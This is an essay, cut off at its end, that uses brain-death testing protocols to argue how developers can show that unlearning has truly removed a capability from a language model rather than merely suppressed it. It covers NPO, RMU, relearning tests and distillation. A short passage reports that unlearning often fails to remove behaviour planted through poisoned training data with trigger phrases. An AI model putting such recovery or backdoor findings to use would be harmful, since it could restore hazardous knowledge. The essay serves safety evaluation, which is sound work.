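# Ruling out confounders before certifying that unlearning has removed a capability: what brain-death protocols can teach

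## What brain-death testing and unlearning are

Doctors use brain-death testing to establish that a patient on a ventilator has permanently lost brain function. Unlearning is the practice of changing a trained AI model so that it loses chosen knowledge or a chosen capability and keeps the rest. Both results are hard to certify because the evidence is a missing response, such as a pupil that does not shrink under a bright light or a model that does not give the answer. The function may be gone, or it may still be there but blocked, for example by a sedative in the patient's blood or by a late stage of the model's processing that holds back an answer earlier stages still compute.

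### The medical protocol

Until the 1950s, death meant that heartbeat and breathing had stopped, and the end of brain function followed from that. Ventilators then made it possible to keep the heart and lungs working after the brain had stopped functioning. Spears, Mian and Greer (2022), in *Brain death*, trace the concept to 1959, when Mollaret and Goulon described a comatose patient who did not breathe and had neither brainstem reflexes nor electrical activity in the brain. A Harvard group proposed the first clinical criteria in 1968. Definitions still differ by country. The United States and most other countries with an official protocol require loss of function across the whole brain, while the United Kingdom requires it only in the brainstem. Whether the loss must be "permanent" or "irreversible" is also disputed. In practice, doctors look for the same three findings under either definition.

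In brain-death testing, coma means that the patient does not respond to sight, sound or touch, and that painful pressure produces no movements except those the spinal cord can generate by itself.

The second finding is that the patient has no brainstem reflexes. The brainstem joins the brain to the spinal cord and contains centers that control breathing and, in part, consciousness. Each reflex runs through it. To test them, the doctor shines a light in each eye, presses a cotton swab on the cornea, and turns the head to see whether the eyes move relative to it. If the brainstem works, ice water in the ear canal makes a comatose patient's eyes drift towards the cold ear, a touch at the back of the throat causes gagging, and a catheter in the windpipe causes a cough.

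Apnea, the third, is the absence of any effort to breathe, which is hard to see while a ventilator is breathing for the patient. Doctors therefore use an apnea test. They supply oxygen, stop the ventilator's breaths and let carbon dioxide build up in the blood, which makes the fluid around the brain more acidic. Spears and colleagues explain that the aim is to stimulate the breathing centers as strongly as possible. Not breathing in response to such a strong stimulus is much better evidence than merely lying still.

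The American Academy of Neurology publishes the current US standard, the *Pediatric and Adult Brain Death/Death by Neurologic Criteria Consensus Practice Guideline* (2023). Its recommendations, which Guideline Central's *Pediatric and Adult Brain Death/Death by Neurologic Criteria* (2023) reproduces, put the findings inside a fixed order:

1. Known cause. Doctors identify a catastrophic brain injury whose mechanism can lead to brain death, and check that the brain scans fit it.
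2. Waiting period. They wait long enough to rule out recovery. After the brain has gone without oxygen, that is at least 24 hours for anyone aged two or over.
3. Exclusion of confounders. A confounder is a condition that makes a function look lost when it is not, or makes the test unreliable. Sedation, cold, low blood pressure, metabolic disturbance and paralyzing drugs all count, and the guideline attaches numerical limits to several of them.
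4. Examination. Doctors test for coma and for each reflex. One examination is the minimum for an adult; children need two, by different clinicians.
5. Apnea test. This follows the last examination, partly because it can destabilize the heart and lungs.
6. Ancillary test. Doctors add a further test, such as a scan of blood flow to the brain, only when they cannot complete or interpret the examination or the apnea test.

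Half of these steps come before the formal examination. Spears and colleagues describe a case that shows why. A patient arrived in a coma after a cardiac arrest, with fixed, wide pupils and no brainstem reflexes, and had received no sedatives. The first scan showed damage from lack of oxygen, but the main structures were intact. The doctors did not declare death because the scan did not show an injury severe enough to explain the absent reflexes. About 36 hours later the patient had not improved, and a new scan showed severe swelling that had forced brain tissue out of place. The doctors then declared death.

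The protocol also allows a response, but not a missing response, to settle the verdict immediately. If the patient takes one spontaneous breath, the apnea test ends and the patient does not meet the criteria. Any other sign of brain activity also rules out brain death, and the guideline forbids doctors to go on to an ancillary test in the hope of a different verdict.

### How unlearning changes a model

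A language model takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It does this through a stack of layers, each of which uses the model's weights to turn the text into a new list of numbers, called activations. The weights are numbers adjusted during training to lower a loss, which is high when the model gives the correct text a low probability. At each step, an algorithm finds the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and moves the weights a little in the opposite direction. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen dataset after the main training.

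Unlearning usually means fine-tuning with a different objective and two datasets. The forget set $D_F$ contains the data whose influence should be removed, and the retain set $D_R$ contains the data on which the model must still perform well. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) is a standard benchmark for unlearning. It fine-tunes models on 20 questions and answers about each of 200 fictional authors, then tests methods for making the models forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Ideally, the resulting model behaves as if it had been trained on only the retain set. A comparable model that was actually trained without the forget set is a never-taught reference. Small experiments can produce one by retraining, but retraining a large model is too expensive, so the methods below serve as less expensive substitutes.

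Write $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ for the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ gives to answer $y$ after question $x$, and $L(D,\theta)$ for the average of $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$ over the question-answer pairs in a dataset $D$. This is the ordinary training loss. Gradient ascent raises $L(D_F,\theta)$, in effect running training backwards on the forget set. Gradient difference adds a term that protects the rest, and minimizes

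$$L_{\text{GD}}(\theta) = -L(D_F,\theta) + L(D_R,\theta).$$

The weakness is in the first term, because the loss on a forgotten answer has no upper limit and training can always raise it by making that answer less probable. *Negative Preference Optimization* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) showed that under plain gradient ascent, the push on an answer hardly weakens after the model has stopped producing it. The weights keep drifting at a steady speed, and the model ends up writing gibberish.

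Their remedy, negative preference optimization (NPO), comes from a method that trains models on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. They dropped the preferred half and treated every answer in the forget set as rejected:

$$L_{\text{NPO}}(\theta) = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{D_F}\!\left[\log\!\left(1+r^{\beta}\right)\right], \qquad r=\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $\mathbb{E}_{D_F}$ is the average over the forget set, $p_0$ is the probability that the model gave the answer before unlearning, and $\beta$ is a positive number that controls how soon the update weakens. Differentiating gives the gradient-ascent step multiplied by $2r^{\beta}/(1+r^{\beta})$. That factor is 1 at the start, when $r=1$, and falls towards 0 as the answer becomes improbable. The fall can be slow. At $\beta = 0.1$, the value that Kaleem (2026) used in *Compared to What?*, the factor is still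 about two thirds when the answer has become a thousand times less probable. As $\beta$ approaches 0, the method becomes gradient ascent. Researchers often add the retain term $L(D_R,\theta)$ to this objective too.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on activations instead of answers. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *The WMDP Benchmark*, together with 4,157 multiple-choice questions that stand in for hazardous knowledge in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. The objective is

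$$L_{\text{RMU}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{D_F}\lVert h_\theta(t) - c\,u\rVert^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{D_R}\lVert h_\theta(t) - h_0(t)\rVert^2,$$

where the averages run over the tokens $t$ of each dataset, $h_\theta(t)$ is the list of activations at one chosen layer, and $h_0(t)$ is the same list in the original model. The double bars with the square stand for squared distance. The vector $u$ is a random direction of length 1, fixed at the outset, $c$ sets how far to push along it, and $\alpha$ weighs the retain term against the forget term. *Forget What Comes Next* (2026) illustrates the effect with a model that should forget that someone's father was a florist and the mother a game developer. If RMU moves the activations for both facts to the same random point, later layers receive identical input for the two parents, and the model has to answer alike for both.

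RMU lowered the accuracy of a model called Zephyr-7B on the biosecurity questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, where guessing among four options gives 25%. The model's score on a general knowledge test fell by only one point. Judged by these scores, the unlearning was close to a complete success, but Li and colleagues noted that the method changes only three layers, and so "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it".

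Their remark applies more widely, because none of these formulas includes the never-taught reference. A model that was never trained on a fact would still assign the right answer a modest probability by chance. Gradient difference and NPO lower that probability without specifying that it should stop at the never-taught level, and RMU's target is a randomly chosen point. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) write most such methods as a removal loss plus a retain loss, with an optional penalty for moving far from the original weights. That penalty is a sensible way to protect the model's other abilities, but it also keeps the model close to a state in which the unwanted knowledge was intact.

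### A failed quiz

In an invented example modeled on Kaleem's experiments, a developer makes up 100 people, assigns each one of twelve birth cities, and fine-tunes a small model until it answers correctly for all 100. One of them, Tamsin Orrell, was born in Lisbon. The developer then puts 48 people, including Orrell, in the forget set and the other 52 in the retain set, and runs NPO with a retain term. Afterwards the model still gives the right city for all 52 people in the retain set. It gives the right city for 4 of the 48 in the forget set, which is the average expected from random guessing among twelve cities. When asked where Orrell was born, it answers Cairo.

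Two different models could produce that score sheet. In one, nothing in the weights ties Orrell to Lisbon any more than to Cairo. This is removal, which means the model has no more of the capability than a comparable model that never learned it, and could not regain it any faster. In the other, the early layers still turn Orrell's name into activations that encode Lisbon, and unlearning has changed only the last few layers, which now convert those activations into something else. This is suppression, which means the capability no longer appears in outputs, but the model still holds what is needed to restore it easily, for instance by a little further fine-tuning.

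The quiz registers only the output of the last layer, and there the two models agree. Bayes' rule makes the point exact:

$$\frac{P(\text{removal}\mid\text{fail})}{P(\text{suppression}\mid\text{fail})} = \frac{P(\text{fail}\mid\text{removal})}{P(\text{fail}\mid\text{suppression})}\times\frac{P(\text{removal})}{P(\text{suppression})}.$$

The left side is the odds of removal against suppression after a wrong answer, and the last fraction is the odds beforehand. If suppression reduces the model to guessing, a wrong answer has a probability of about 11/12 under either hypothesis. The middle fraction is then 1, so the odds don't change, and asking more questions of the same sort doesn't change them either.

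Kaleem deliberately built the second kind of model by freezing the lower layers of a model that had learned the facts and applying unlearning only to the layers above. The frozen layers were identical to the original, so they still encoded the facts. Kaleem then measured how well the answers distinguished this model from one that had never been taught the facts, on a scale where 0.5 means not at all and 1 means perfectly. The result was between 0.51 and 0.58 across two small language models, and rewording the questions did not help.

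Harder questions can reveal some suppressed knowledge that simple ones miss. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) reports that, for most of the models it tested and for five unlearning methods including NPO and RMU, questions that require several linked facts recovered more of the supposedly forgotten material than direct questions did. A score well above guessing is a clear sign that unlearning has failed. But if the model fails the harder questions too, the knowledge may be either gone or still suppressed. A refusal is no more informative than a wrong answer, and Xu and colleagues state that refusal alone does not establish removal.

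The example is also an easy case, because isolated facts that a developer has just added are easier to unlearn than what a model learned in its main training. *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026) compared real faces and landmarks with invented ones in two models that handle images and text, and found that NPO made performance collapse much faster on the invented ones.

Papers draw the line between removal and suppression in different places. *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) counts knowledge as suppressed if a prompt, password or trigger can bring the answer back without any change to the weights. By that test, NPO and RMU count as erasure, even though light fine-tuning can restore some of the lost knowledge. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) reserves "true forgetting" for equivalence with a model trained from scratch without the forget set, and puts a middle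 level of weakened, partly recoverable knowledge between that and suppression. The appropriate line depends on what access users will have. The looser one may be enough for a company that keeps its weights private and allows no fine-tuning. For a model that anyone can download and retrain, only the stricter one is much use, and the definition of removal above follows it.

### The cost of being wrong

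False certification means declaring a function gone when it is still present or recoverable. In a hospital, it can lead doctors to stop the ventilator or surgeons to take organs when the patient is not dead. In a model, the knowledge developers most want to remove is dangerous. *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Barez, Fu and colleagues, 2025) discusses knowledge that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A developer who wrongly certifies that such knowledge has been removed may release the model with weaker safeguards, and once the weights are public, nobody can recall the copies.

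Too much caution can also do harm. A hospital may keep ventilating a patient who has died while the family waits. A developer who is never satisfied may keep unlearning until the model loses useful knowledge too; Li and colleagues found that RMU sharply lowered scores in introductory virology and computer security. However, a later test can end an unnecessary delay, and a developer can go back to an earlier copy of the model. These remedies don't exist for a patient wrongly declared dead or a model wrongly released, which is a reason to put the burden of proof on whoever claims that the function is gone.

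By analogy with brain-death testing, one might suggest that developers should draw no conclusion from a failed quiz until they have ruled out anything that might be blocking the answer. The analogy may hold for some parts of the protocol and fail for others, so each part needs to be checked against research on models. A sedative imitates brain death by accident, whereas gradient difference and NPO directly train the model to give the tested answer a lower probability, so the unlearning method can itself be the confounder. Developers can also run tests on a copy of a model that doctors could not run on a patient, and if the model is small enough, they can train a reference model that was never taught the capability and compare the two.

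## What it means for a function to be gone

Testing whether a function is gone requires first deciding what counts as gone. Doctors, lawyers and philosophers have argued about this for decades with regard to the brain. Much of the argument is about whether the loss has to be "permanent" or "irreversible", and a patient can meet one description but not the other.

### Permanent or irreversible

People who say that a function is gone may mean that it will not return by itself, that nobody will restore it, or that nobody could restore it even if they tried. The neurologist James Bernat calls a loss permanent if the function will not come back by itself and doctors have decided not to try to restore it. He calls it irreversible only if no known technology could restore it. *The Concept of Death and Deceased Organ Donation*, which sets out his distinction, adds that every irreversible loss is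 also permanent, though a permanent loss may be reversible.

Suppose doctors withdraw life support from a dying adult and the heart stops. In *Foundations for consensus on establishing a unified definition of death*, Procaccio, Glazier and colleagues (2026) surveyed 42 experts from 18 countries, who agreed that after five minutes without circulation the heart will not restart by itself. If nobody intends to restart it, the loss is permanent but not irreversible, because a resuscitation team might still have restarted it.

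In January 2025, the UK replaced "irreversible" with "permanent" in its definition of death. *A Code of Practice for the diagnosis and confirmation of death* (2025), from the Academy of Medical Royal Colleges, defines death as the permanent loss of both the capacity for consciousness and the capacity to breathe. The original code of 1976 also used "permanent", but the 1998 and 2008 versions used "irreversible". The Academy went back to the older word because it found it clearer and simpler, because a growing number of other countries use it, and because it better matches how doctors confirm most deaths. The last reason applies mainly to deaths after cardiac arrest, where doctors don't ordinarily prove that resuscitation would have failed. Most UK deaths are of this kind, and doctors confirm only about 1,500 a year by testing the brain.

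The Uniform Determination of Death Act, a model statute for US states, defines death as either "irreversible cessation of circulatory and respiratory functions" or "irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem" (reprinted in *Guidelines for the determination of death*, 1981). Clinton (2025), in *Defining Death Anew*, counts 37 states that have adopted it. However, The Hospitalist reports that the American Academy of Neurology's 2023 guideline uses "permanent" instead of "irreversible", so doctors in those states follow a medical standard whose wording differs from the law's.

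The case for "permanent" is that doctors can establish it. To prove that a loss is "irreversible", they would have to try every way of restoring the function, and UT Southwestern's *New Brain Death Practice Guidelines Aim to Build Public's Trust* warns that the word invites disputes about which attempts they owe the patient. Such attempts could prolong dying without changing the outcome. If "irreversible" means that no known technology could restore the function, a new machine could also change which patients count as dead, even if their condition was the same. UT Southwestern mentions experiments in which a pumping system restored some functions in pig brains four hours after blood flow had stopped, including activity at the junctions between nerve cells, though that is a long way from restoring a mind.

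The argument for "irreversible" is that it describes only the patient's condition, whereas "permanent" also depends on what doctors will do. If two patients are in the same physical state but a doctor is about to restore a function in one of them, only the other has lost it permanently. Fitzsimmons, Drabiak and Shetty (2025), in *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis*, object that "permanent" records a decision not to find out whether the condition could be reversed. The American College of Physicians' *New ACP paper addresses ethical issues in determining death* (2023) recommends using "permanent" for circulation and "irreversible" for the brain. Fernando Goldenberg, a neurologist at the University of Chicago, told The Hospitalist that he agreed with the College. In his view, brain death means damage so profound that an attempt to reverse it would fail, and "permanent" suggests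 damage that might be reversible.

The choice between "permanent" and "irreversible" matters less for the brain than for the heart. According to *Donation after brain circulation determination of death*, no available technology can restore brain function once the tests have confirmed its loss. If that is right, a correctly diagnosed patient meets both descriptions for now, and the dispute is about what the certificate should state. Procaccio and colleagues surveyed a panel that favored "permanent", and they see the result as a reason to revise laws that still use "irreversible". But the panel was not neutral, because more than 80% of its members had published on organ donation or transplantation, a field in which waiting for proof of irreversibility can leave organs unusable.

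### The entire brain and the bedside tests

The Act also requires the loss of "all functions of the entire brain", but the bedside tests do not cover all of them. Doctors test responsiveness, brainstem reflexes and breathing, but not the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain that helps control hormones, body temperature and water balance. When the hypothalamus stops working, the kidneys can produce large volumes of dilute urine. Some patients who meet every bedside criterion never develop this problem, which suggests that part of their hypothalamus still works.

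Fitzsimmons and colleagues cite estimates that this happens in anywhere from 9% to 90% of patients declared brain-dead, and *A survey of American neurologists about brain death* estimates that the hypothalamus still controls hormones in more than half of correctly diagnosed cases. The true figure seems uncertain, but even the lowest estimate is too high to dismiss as a rare exception.

The law requires every brain function to have stopped, but the examination does not check whether the brain still regulates water. Doctors can therefore follow the guideline perfectly and declare a person dead who is still alive under the statute. Fitzsimmons and colleagues call these cases false positives. They differ from reported reversals, in which a patient showed signs such as breathing after the declaration, because they don't require the patient to recover a function that had stopped.

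The American Academy of Neurology accepts that hormone control can persist after brain death but holds that this does not contradict the whole-brain standard. Its position statement, *Brain death, the determination of brain death, and member guidance* (Russell, Epstein and colleagues, 2019), suggests that the blood supply of the hypothalamus may shelter it from the pressure that destroys the rest of the brain. The statement argues that doctors need not prove that every neuron has died to declare brain death, just as they do not prove that every heart muscle cell has died when they declare death after the heart stops.

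I'd be cautious about that comparison if the claim were only about stray cells, but a working hypothalamus is more than that.

Keeping the body's water in balance is an organized function of the kind the Act names. The survey also lists the defenses that these functions are insignificant, not critical, or replaceable by treatment, and gives objections to each. "Insignificant" looks like a label chosen to save the diagnosis. "Critical" is circular if it means "needed for life" and death means losing whatever is critical. If replaceable functions don't count, then breathing, which a ventilator replaces, shouldn't count either, and consciousness would be the only test left. Joffe, Khaira and de Caen (2021), in *The intractable problems with brain death and possible solutions*, also call it ad hoc to pick out some replaceable brain functions as critical.

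The Academy of Neurology's reply is weak as a reading of "all functions of the entire brain", but it works much better as a defense of a narrower definition, such as the UK's. The UK definition requires the loss of only two capacities, consciousness and breathing, and the UK code accepts that other neurological functions may continue. A hypothalamus that still regulates water gives no reason to think that the patient is aware or could breathe.

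Clinton traces the gap to the drafters of the Act, who avoided the philosophical questions so that more states would adopt it. An attempt to revise the Act stalled in 2023. Some neurologists had wanted to change the law to fit the tests, but the American College of Physicians wants to change the tests instead. Fitzsimmons and colleagues suggest that hospitals add a check of the hypothalamus.

A developer can create the same mismatch by announcing that a model has lost its hazardous knowledge of biology when the evidence is a low score on a list of questions. The developer can also fix it in the same way, by running more tests or making a narrower claim.

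### Why models need a comparison

Stored weights do not change by themselves, so a capability will not return unless someone does something to the model or its input. Whether anyone will restore it depends on who has the weights, but someone could restore it in any model that can still learn. A model that has never encountered Tamsin Orrell, the invented person from Lisbon, can learn her birthplace from a little fine-tuning. Even this model would fail a standard of absolute irreversibility, although it clearly lacks the knowledge before fine-tuning.

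Requiring physical destruction does not solve the problem either. Clinton describes a 1979 article in which Paul Byrne and two colleagues argued that only destruction of the whole brain, not loss of function alone, could prove that a patient was dead. The equivalent for one capability would be to find and delete the part of the model that stores it. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues explain in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (2024) that nobody can do this cleanly, because a model does not hold separate pieces of information the way a database does.

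The usual standard is therefore a comparison called retraining-indistinguishability: the unlearned model should be indistinguishable from one trained from scratch without the forget set. Training involves chance, for example in the starting weights and the order of the data, so the comparison is between two distributions of models. Let $U$ be a model produced by training on everything and then unlearning, and $V$ a model retrained without the forget set. A common version of the standard requires, for every set $S$ of possible models,

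$$\Pr[U\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[V\in S]+\delta \quad\text{and}\quad \Pr[V\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[U\in S]+\delta.$$

The numbers $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ set how much the distributions may differ, and if both are 0 the distributions must be identical. For example, let $S$ contain all models that answer "Lisbon" when asked about Orrell, and suppose that one retrained model in twelve gives this correct answer by luck. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0$, between about 7.5% and 9.2% of the models that the unlearning procedure produces must answer "Lisbon". A procedure whose models never give that answer fails, because avoiding the correct answer so reliably is a sign of having learned it.

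This standard rules out a model that is worse than the never-taught reference, which the definition of removal given earlier allows. The earlier definition, which only rules out a better model, is enough for a dangerous capability, but a developer who claims that the data has left no influence needs to show that the model is neither better nor worse than the reference.

Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, argue that researchers should use the term "machine unlearning" only for making a model indistinguishable from one retrained without a precisely specified forget set. They say that much of the work called unlearning is really suppression, editing or refusal, and that its success measures reward a model for failing to answer. For example, a blanket refusal can push a score to zero even though a retrained model would have given a partly correct answer. The TOFU benchmark includes a retrained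 reference model, but Yoon and colleagues note that several later papers used the benchmark without it.

Their classification also shows that a method's label proves little about whether it removes a capability. It lists gradient ascent and NPO as ways to suppress outputs. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025) classifies the same two methods as "removal-intended" because it sorts methods by their designers' aim, but it also cites findings that many such methods may work more like suppression.

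An obvious objection is that nobody will retrain a frontier model to check a deletion. Yoon and colleagues reply that a claim means the same thing however expensive it is to check. Developers can use a substitute, such as the last saved copy of the model from before the forget set entered training, as long as they state what it approximates. This seems right, though a substitute with less training overall may learn more slowly for reasons unrelated to the forget set.

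Bogen and colleagues raise a more serious problem, which is that a model retrained without chosen documents can still infer things that no document in its training data states. They discuss an image model that could still generate pictures of Mickey Mouse even though its training data included him only in personal photographs, with no unlicensed copyrighted images. Developers also have to decide how much to remove. The model can work out what is missing if they remove too little, but removing everything related also takes away a great deal that nobody wanted to delete. Developers can suppress an output instead, but that does not remove the data's influence.

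Yoon and colleagues largely accept this. They say that if the information remains in the permitted data, a correctly unlearned model should still be able to answer, and that a developer who wants it not to answer has a different goal. That keeps the definition consistent, but for safety, matching a never-taught reference is reassuring only if the reference is harmless. A developer therefore has to measure what the reference can do as well as how closely the unlearned model matches it.

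### The relearning ratio

Yoon and colleagues recommend testing whether fine-tuning brings a capability back more readily in the unlearned model than in a retrained one. A simple ratio can express the result. Train both models on the same examples with the same settings, and stop each when it reaches a chosen score on a fixed test. Then

$$R=\frac{T_u}{T_0},$$

where $T_u$ is the amount of training the unlearned model needed and $T_0$ is the amount the never-taught reference needed.

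In a hypothetical case, both models initially score no better than guessing. The unlearned model reaches the target after 50 training steps and the reference after 1,000, so $R=50/1000=0.05$. The unlearned model had a large head start that the initial quiz did not detect. Its 50 steps would mean little without the reference. If the reference had needed 60 steps, $R$ would be about 0.83, and the quick recovery would mostly show that the material is easy to learn.

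We would expect a ratio near 1 after removal, but damage to the model can produce one too. Suppose unlearning has left the model slow to learn anything, so that it needs 2,000 steps for an unrelated task that the reference learns in 1,000. If it had no head start on the forgotten capability, its ratio there should be around 2. A ratio of 0.9 would look almost perfect but would suggest that much of the capability had survived. Timing both models on an unrelated task is an easy way to catch this.

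The ratio also leaves out the absolute cost. If teaching the reference costs $10 million, a ratio of 0.05 still means that relearning costs $500,000, but if it costs $100, relearning costs only $100 even at a ratio of 1. The result also depends on the training data, the settings and the target score. A model might regain basic competence almost immediately but expert competence no faster than the reference. Someone trying to restore the capability will look for the cheapest route, so a high ratio from one training recipe is weak evidence that the capability is gone. Retrained references also differ somewhat from one another, so small departures from 1 are hard to interpret.

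### Listed facts and capabilities that carry over

The ratio can fail for isolated facts. A relearning test fine-tunes the model on part of the forgotten material and measures how much of the rest returns. Suppose the developer retrains the model on the birthplaces of 24 of the 48 people in the forget set, then tests it on the other 24, including Orrell. The first group's birthplaces don't predict the second group's, so the never-taught reference will stay at chance however long it trains, and $T_0$ has no finite value. A better test gives both models the same amount of training and compares their scores. If the unlearned model scores clearly above chance, it must have kept something.

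Long multiplication is different because a model that practices on some problems can learn the method and solve others. The reference will therefore eventually reach the target too, so the ratio has a clear meaning. Yoon and colleagues call a competence a "derived capability" if a model plausibly gained it from the forget set and it extends beyond the examples in that set.

Their main illustration is a developer who trains a model, without permission, on worked mathematical solutions written by another company's model. The company later demands that the developer make the model unlearn them. If the model then refuses to answer those questions, the developer may appear to have complied, but the model may still be better at mathematics because of the solutions. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model trained without the solutions gets 40% on new problems, the model trained with them gets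 65%, and the unlearned model gets 63%. The unlearned model has kept 23 of the 25 points gained, or 92%, even if it can't answer any question from the forget set.

Data poisoning provides real evidence of the same kind. An attacker adds examples to the training data to change how the model behaves elsewhere, for instance whenever a trigger phrase appears. Yoon and colleagues cite experiments by Pawelczyk and others in which the forget set consisted entirely of poisoned examples. Across several attacks and types of model, existing unlearning methods often failed to remove the behavior the examples had caused.

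Retraining-indistinguishability requires the unlearned model to lose a derived capability, even a useful one, to the extent that the retrained model lacks it. Using a method that deliberately preserves the capability may be a good product decision, but Yoon and colleagues would not call that method unlearning.

The standard is harder to apply to dangerous capabilities, because there may be no definite set of documents to leave out when retraining. Yoon and colleagues make this point about the WMDP benchmark, whose questions do not correspond to a specified part of the training data. A model could fail every question in the benchmark and still be able to plan an attack that the benchmark does not mention. To test for that, a developer needs to give the model and the reference model the same problems, none of which appeared in the forget set or the unlearning data.

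## Why a known cause is required first

A developer who has defined what counts as removal still has to decide which models are worth testing for it. Doctors face a similar decision about which patients to evaluate for brain death. In the United States, the recommendations that Guideline Central reproduces say doctors may not start the evaluation until they have found the cause of the coma. If the cause is loss of oxygen to the brain, for example, the brain scan should show the kind and severity of damage that such a loss would produce.

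The rule holds even for a patient who is comatose, does not breathe and has no brainstem reflexes. If doctors can't identify a suitable cause, they should look for another diagnosis instead of starting the evaluation, because a treatable condition such as Guillain-Barré syndrome, a disease of the nerves outside the brain, may look like brain death. Doctors must find suitable brain damage as well as a suitable mechanism, which is why the first scan did not settle the case of the cardiac-arrest patient described earlier.

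### What a pass is worth

Bayes' rule shows why the cause matters so much. Suppose a model passes a test if it behaves like a never-taught reference, for example by relearning no faster. With invented figures, 95% of models pass if the capability is truly gone, and 30% pass if it is only suppressed. If $p$ is the probability of removal before the test, then

$$P(\text{removal}\mid\text{pass})=\frac{0.95\,p}{0.95\,p+0.30\,(1-p)}.$$

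If an unlearning method removes a capability from 900 of 1,000 models and only suppresses it in the other 100, a test that passes 95% of the first group and 30% of the second will pass 855 models without the capability and 30 with it suppressed. About 97% of the models that pass have therefore lost the capability. If the method removes the capability from only 200 of the 1,000 models, the test, at the same rates, passes 190 of them and 240 of the 800 suppressed ones, so only about 44% of the models that pass have lost it.

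More testing helps less than one might expect because tests of the same model are rarely independent. Each pass multiplies the odds of removal by 0.95/0.30, or about 3.2, so four independent passes would raise a 20% chance of removal to about 96%. But a form of suppression that survives one relearning recipe will probably survive a similar one, so the second pass adds less evidence. Bedside tests for brain death have the same problem. Guillain-Barré syndrome can take away movement, reflexes and breathing together, so several missing responses can have one cause.

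The cause can also change the test's error rate. If a developer trained the model on something close to the test, perhaps 90% of suppressed models would pass instead of 30%, and a pass would raise a 20% chance of removal to only about 21%. This supports a strict rule, because if the cause of a missing function is unknown, so is the tests' error rate in such cases.

A good cause doesn't excuse a failed test. In the 90% group, a model that fails has only a 39% chance of removal.

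For a model, the closest equivalent to a cause is how the developer changed or trained it. The developer may have edited the trained model's outputs, distilled an unlearned model into a new one, left the data out of training, or confined the knowledge to weights that could later be deleted. Models with different histories can get the same quiz score, so the question is whether the history predicts what happens afterwards.

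### Same answers, different weights

Gradient difference and NPO don't aim for the level of a model that was never taught the capability, which might explain their failures. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when that level is the target.

The researchers trained a model with 100 million parameters on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean. They also trained a never-taught reference, which they called an "oracle", on the English alone. In a second experiment, a model with 300 million parameters learned all four arithmetic operations, while its oracle was trained on more English text in place of multiplication and division.

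Lee and colleagues then trained two students to copy each oracle. One student started from the weights of the model that had learned everything, and the other started from random weights. Training minimized the Kullback-Leibler divergence

$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_y p(y)\log\frac{p(y)}{q(y)},$$

where $p(y)$ is the probability that the oracle gives to the next token $y$, and $q(y)$ is the student's. The divergence is zero only if the two agree about every token. The training text included the unwanted material, so the students learned to be exactly as bad at Korean, or at multiplication, as a model that had never studied it. For both students the divergence fell almost to zero.

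Finally, the researchers fine-tuned the oracle and both students on the forgotten material for 500 steps. They repeated this at ten learning rates and took the best result an attacker could have obtained at each point. The student that started from the fully trained weights quickly regained the skill, while the one that started from random weights relearned it about as slowly as the oracle.

The two students gave nearly identical answers but had different starting points, which is unusually direct evidence that a model's history matters. It also suggests that output editing would only suppress the capability, even if a developer knew exactly how a never-taught model would answer and trained the existing model to answer that way.

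The experiment used small models, and Korean made up half of the language model's training data, a far larger share than any hazardous subject would in practice. Despite these limits, evaluators should start by assuming that editing a model probably did not remove the capability, however good the model's answers look.

### Distilling an unlearned model

A developer who already had an oracle would simply use it. Lee and colleagues therefore replaced the oracle with a model that had gone through ordinary unlearning. They used gradient difference, RMU and maximum entropy (MaxEnt), which trains a model to spread its predictions evenly over possible tokens when given forget-set text. They then distilled each unlearned model by training a randomly initialized student of the same size to reproduce its outputs.

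The students relearned much more slowly than their teachers, and some were nearly as slow as a model trained on filtered data. This is probably because a student learns only from its teacher's outputs, so it can't learn knowledge that remains in the teacher's weights but no longer affects those outputs.

Distillation is therefore only as good as the teacher's suppression. In the arithmetic experiment, the student of the RMU model improved less than the other students. Its teacher still got 6.8% of the problems it was meant to forget right and only 62% of those it was meant to retain, against 1.3% and 80% for the MaxEnt teacher. Lee and colleagues suggest that this poorer starting point explains the difference. Naming distillation as the cause of a missing capability is thus incomplete without a description of what the teacher could still do.

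Training a new student from scratch is expensive, so the researchers also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. Their method, Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs (UNDO), starts the student from

$$\theta_{\text{student}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N,$$

where $N$ is a set of random weights, $\beta$ sets their scale, and $\alpha$ sets the amount of damage. At $\alpha=0$ the student is just the unlearned model, and at $\alpha=\beta=1$ it is completely new. More damage made relearning slower but repair more expensive. At its strongest setting UNDO matched the robustness of retraining on perfectly filtered data with 60–80% of the computation, and it needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data.

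Here $\alpha$ is a little like the severity of a brain injury. The developer knows its exact value, but the amount needed varies by capability. An $\alpha$ of 0.2 already helped noticeably with Korean, while arithmetic needed at least 0.55. A certificate would have to show that the damage was enough for the capability in question.

The evidence is also weaker on a more realistic task. In Lee and colleagues' test on Gemma-2-2B, an existing model with about two billion parameters, UNDO slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and cybersecurity, but the model's general knowledge score fell by about 4.9%. Other methods had similar trade-offs between robustness and general ability. The researchers suspect they repaired the model too little, since they distilled on text equal to only 0.015% of its original training data, compared with 20–35% in the smaller experiments.

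### Leaving the data out

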